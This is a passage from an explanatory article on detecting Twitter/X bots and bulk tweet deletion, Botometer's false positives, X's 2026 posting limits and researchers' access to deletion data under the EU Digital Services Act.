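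Botometer's critics object mainly to false positives, people it labels as bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested an earlier model, Botometer v3, on 4,134 accounts every day for three months. The accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament as well as openly declared bots. They weighted the results to represent a population with 15% bots, in line with an earlier estimate for Twitter. When they counted every account scoring above 0.76 as a bot, 41% of the accounts they flagged belonged to people, and they missed about 80% of the bots.

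When most accounts are human, even a low error rate can mean that many of the flagged accounts belong to people. Among 100,000 accounts, 15,000 would be bots, and the test would find about 3,000 of them. If those 3,000 are 59% of the flagged accounts, the other 41% are about 2,100 people, or only 2.5% of the 85,000 humans. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) reports more recent errors. In May 2022, Botometer gave both of President Biden's accounts, @POTUS and @JoeBiden, 3.8 on its public scale of 0 to 5.

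Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had misclassified and found automation for one, whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. They accepted that a newer version of Botometer performed better. The makers also recommend comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups instead of counting every account above a cut-off as a bot.

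Torres-Lugo and colleagues followed that advice, so the 41% figure doesn't apply directly to their result. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also distrust group comparisons, because they found that groups with the same proportion of bots could have quite different scores. The daily deleters may have scored higher because more of them were bots, or because they differed from occasional deleters in some other way, such as language. Automation isn't proof of abuse either, since someone whose software erases every tweet after a month could delete tweets every day for harmless reasons.

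A week before the study appeared, Menczer raised deletion in a public argument about how many bots Twitter had. Elon Musk, who was buying the company, disputed its claim that fewer than 5% of accounts were fake or spam. Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer wrote in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that the share had become very difficult to estimate, partly because inauthentic accounts can escape detection by "automatically posting and deleting large volumes of content". They added that outsiders cannot see IP addresses or phone numbers, and that people and software often share control of an account. They thought the overall percentage mattered less than the harm these accounts did, and that whether it was 5% or 20% made little difference to individual users, whose experience depended on whom they followed and which topics interested them.

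Deletion is a particular problem for detectors that analyse tweets. The full version of Botometer uses an account's 200 most recent tweets, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that v3 could not score an account with no tweets. BotometerLite avoids this problem because it needs only the profile.

### How many accounts did Twitter suspend?

On 12 September 2021, about three and a half months after the collection ended, Torres-Lugo and colleagues looked up the accounts again and found these suspensions:

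| Category | Share suspended | Accounts suspended | Accounts in category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | 20.1% | 379 | 1,884 |
| One-day deleters | 7.3% | 579,933 | 7,938,077 |
| 30-days deleters | 6.4% | 1,725 | 27,065 |
| Suspicious deleters | 0.76% | 13 | 1,715 |

The researchers took the last row as a sign that Twitter had not clamped down on flooding. But a failure to notice the flooding can't alone explain such a low figure, because Twitter should still have suspended some of these accounts for other offences. At the one-day deleters' rate, it would have suspended about 125 of them.

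Part of the gap probably comes from how the researchers selected the accounts. They could identify an account as a suspicious deleter only if they had its tweet count on consecutive days, and Twitter did not provide counts for suspended accounts. The other categories could include accounts that were already suspended during the collection. The paper does not adjust for this difference.

Some suspicious deleters may also have done nothing wrong, in which case Twitter would have had no reason to suspend them. Outdated tweet counts could have made ordinary clean-ups look like flooding, and accounts such as @AmazonHelp may have had permission to exceed the limit.

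The 120 accounts that exceeded the limit on more than one day provide a better test. The researchers did not report how many of these were suspended, but it was at most 13, so at least 107 were not suspended at the time of the lookup. Unless most of those had permission to exceed the limit or were included because of counting errors, Twitter was either tolerating repeated flooding or using penalties that the lookup would have missed, such as milder restrictions or suspensions that had already been lifted.

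Twitter had suspended a fifth of the coordinated accounts, nearly three times the rate for one-day deleters. This somewhat supports the researchers' suspicions about the coordinated accounts, but it doesn't show that Twitter had noticed the repeated likes. Twitter could have suspended the accounts for spam or something else.

### What could a platform do?

A platform can prevent flooding by counting every post an account makes, including those it later deletes. The platform processes each post itself, so it doesn't need to estimate anything from tweet counts. Under this rule, the account in the researchers' six-round example would have to stop after the first round.

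This rule would not affect people who delete tweets for privacy. A journalist who clears out old tweets, for example, would use none of that day's allowance. A cap on deletions would also restrict flooding, but it would limit how many old tweets the journalist could delete.

People who delete a post to fix a mistake would use up a second post when they publish the corrected version. This hardly matters with a limit of 2,400 posts but could with a much lower one. A platform could leave a few quick corrections a day out of the count without letting anyone flood the site.

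When ranking trending topics, by contrast, a platform should subtract deleted tweets. If Twitter had done this, the attackers in Turkey would have had to leave their tweets up for longer, where users and spam filters could find them.

A ranking system could count only one like per account on each post, however many times the account likes and unlikes it. Repeated likes would then have no extra effect, and the platform would not have to judge anyone's motives. The platform could also flag accounts that unlike the same post five or more times, the threshold the researchers used, and check whether several of them act at the same moments. Because it can see likes as they happen, it could do this without waiting for the author to delete the post.

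A platform should investigate a flagged account before suspending it. Pote and colleagues showed with the RoundYearFun games that an app can like posts without the account owner's knowledge. In such cases, blocking the app would do more good than suspending its users.

### X's rules in 2026

X now prohibits much of this behaviour. Its *Authenticity* policy, dated April 2025, bans "posting and deleting the same content repeatedly". That would cover an account that posts an advertisement, deletes it and posts it again, but not clearly one that floods the platform with different posts. X separately bans bulk posting that disrupts other people's experience.

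X also prohibits users from coordinating to exchange likes, reposts or follows, and from paying others to inflate these numbers. Follow trains appear to break this rule. X doesn't specifically mention repeated liking and unliking, but a group that did this to promote a post would probably break the rules on coordination. Someone acting alone might still break a rule against aggressive or automated engagement meant to attract attention.

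X's penalties range from making a user solve a puzzle to suspending them permanently, and it may also hide posts from search results and recommendations. X holds users responsible for outside apps they authorise, so people whose accounts liked posts through a game could face penalties.

In May 2026, X reduced the daily limit for unverified accounts. The limit is now 50 original posts and 200 replies, according to X's help page. Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day* describes this as a quiet change from the previous limit of 2,400 and suggests it could be part of X's efforts against spam and bots. The lower limit also gives people a reason to pay for verification, which starts at $3 a month.

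Further down the same help page, X still refers to a limit of 2,400 posts a day. This number may be left over from the old rules, or it may be the limit for verified accounts, for which X gives no other figure. X no longer explains on the page whether reposts count.

X also does not say whether deleted posts count towards the limit. If they don't, an unverified account could get around it by posting and deleting in batches of 50. Reaching 2,400 original posts in a day would take 48 batches, which X's undisclosed limits for shorter periods might prevent, but a spammer could pay the $3 instead.

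### Who can study deletions now?

Without deletion data, outsiders cannot tell how well X enforces these rules. Torres-Lugo and colleagues called on platforms to give academic researchers deletion metadata and, with privacy safeguards, the deleted content itself. Researchers could use the content to study the effects of abusive posts and look for patterns that distinguish suspicious deleters from other users. Twitter had begun to let developers check the status of particular tweets and accounts, but this does little for researchers who don't yet know which accounts to check.

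The objection is that deletion would no longer protect people. Someone who deletes a post out of regret or fear of harassment wants it gone, and a research archive could leak. Menczer and his colleagues acknowledged the conflict between protecting privacy and fighting abuse. They did not propose specific safeguards, but a platform could replace account names with codes, include only accounts with extreme numbers of deletions, or require researchers to work on its own secure computers.

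The objection is weaker for metadata, which contains no text. Metadata can still be revealing, for example if it shows a politician deleted 5,000 posts the night before announcing a campaign. But Twitter was already selling it to companies, so it would be hard to justify denying it to academics bound by the same conditions. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, make a similar argument about public posts, which X sold to anyone paying $5,000 a month. The argument doesn't extend to deleted text, because the Compliance Firehose existed to make companies erase it.

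X still provides deletion notices only to Enterprise customers. X's *About the Enterprise API* lists no price and refers buyers to the sales team. X lists deleted posts but not removed likes among the events in its compliance streams, so a subscriber could look for flooding but could not repeat the study of unlikes in the same way. Enterprise customers can also get a stream of all likes, which might show repeated liking directly. X ended free API access after Musk took over, and Yang and colleagues report that many research projects stopped as a result.

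Researchers can also request data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. They can ask a platform directly for public data under Article 40(12), or apply for wider access through a vetting process under Article 40(4), as Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

A deleted post is no longer public, so Article 40(12) probably doesn't cover it. But the provision includes real-time data where technically possible, so a researcher who records posts as they appear can count them before they are deleted. This depends on the data arriving quickly. Bekavac and Palmieri found that research tools from Meta and TikTok added content up to four days late by default, and therefore never included stories or live streams. With a similar delay, X's data would miss posts that an account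 deleted after four hours.

X has resisted sharing even public data. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined it €120 million in the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act. The grounds were misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising database and barriers to researchers (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. X was accepting 4.7% of researchers' applications in May 2024. It had also turned away applicants from outside the EU, which the Commission ruled it could not do. A team in Indiana could therefore apply if its research contributed to understanding risks in the EU.

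Researchers have also won access in court. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data, without quotas, until 30 June for a study of the Hungarian elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), writing from the winning side in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, report that the court accepted the search for coordinated inauthentic behaviour as research into systemic risk. That would help anyone studying networks of fake likes, although other German courts do not have to follow the ruling.

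In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with its decision. X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process applications faster and lift its contractual ban on scraping by those researchers (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to do this, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient.

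Before the plan, X had given no researchers direct access, according to a public tracker of applications cited by Samuel (2026) in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*. X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*. Samuel warns that a successful appeal could change platforms' obligations to researchers.

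Deletion records are more likely to come under Article 40(4), which took full effect only in October 2025. The first requests were still being prepared in May 2026, when the Commission and national regulators discussed them with platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Applicants must show that the data is necessary for studying a systemic risk, and Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues find in *The Great Data Standoff* that the term's legal meaning is still uncertain. To repeat the 2022 study this way, a team would have to convince a regulator that bulk deletion or fake likes pose such a risk.
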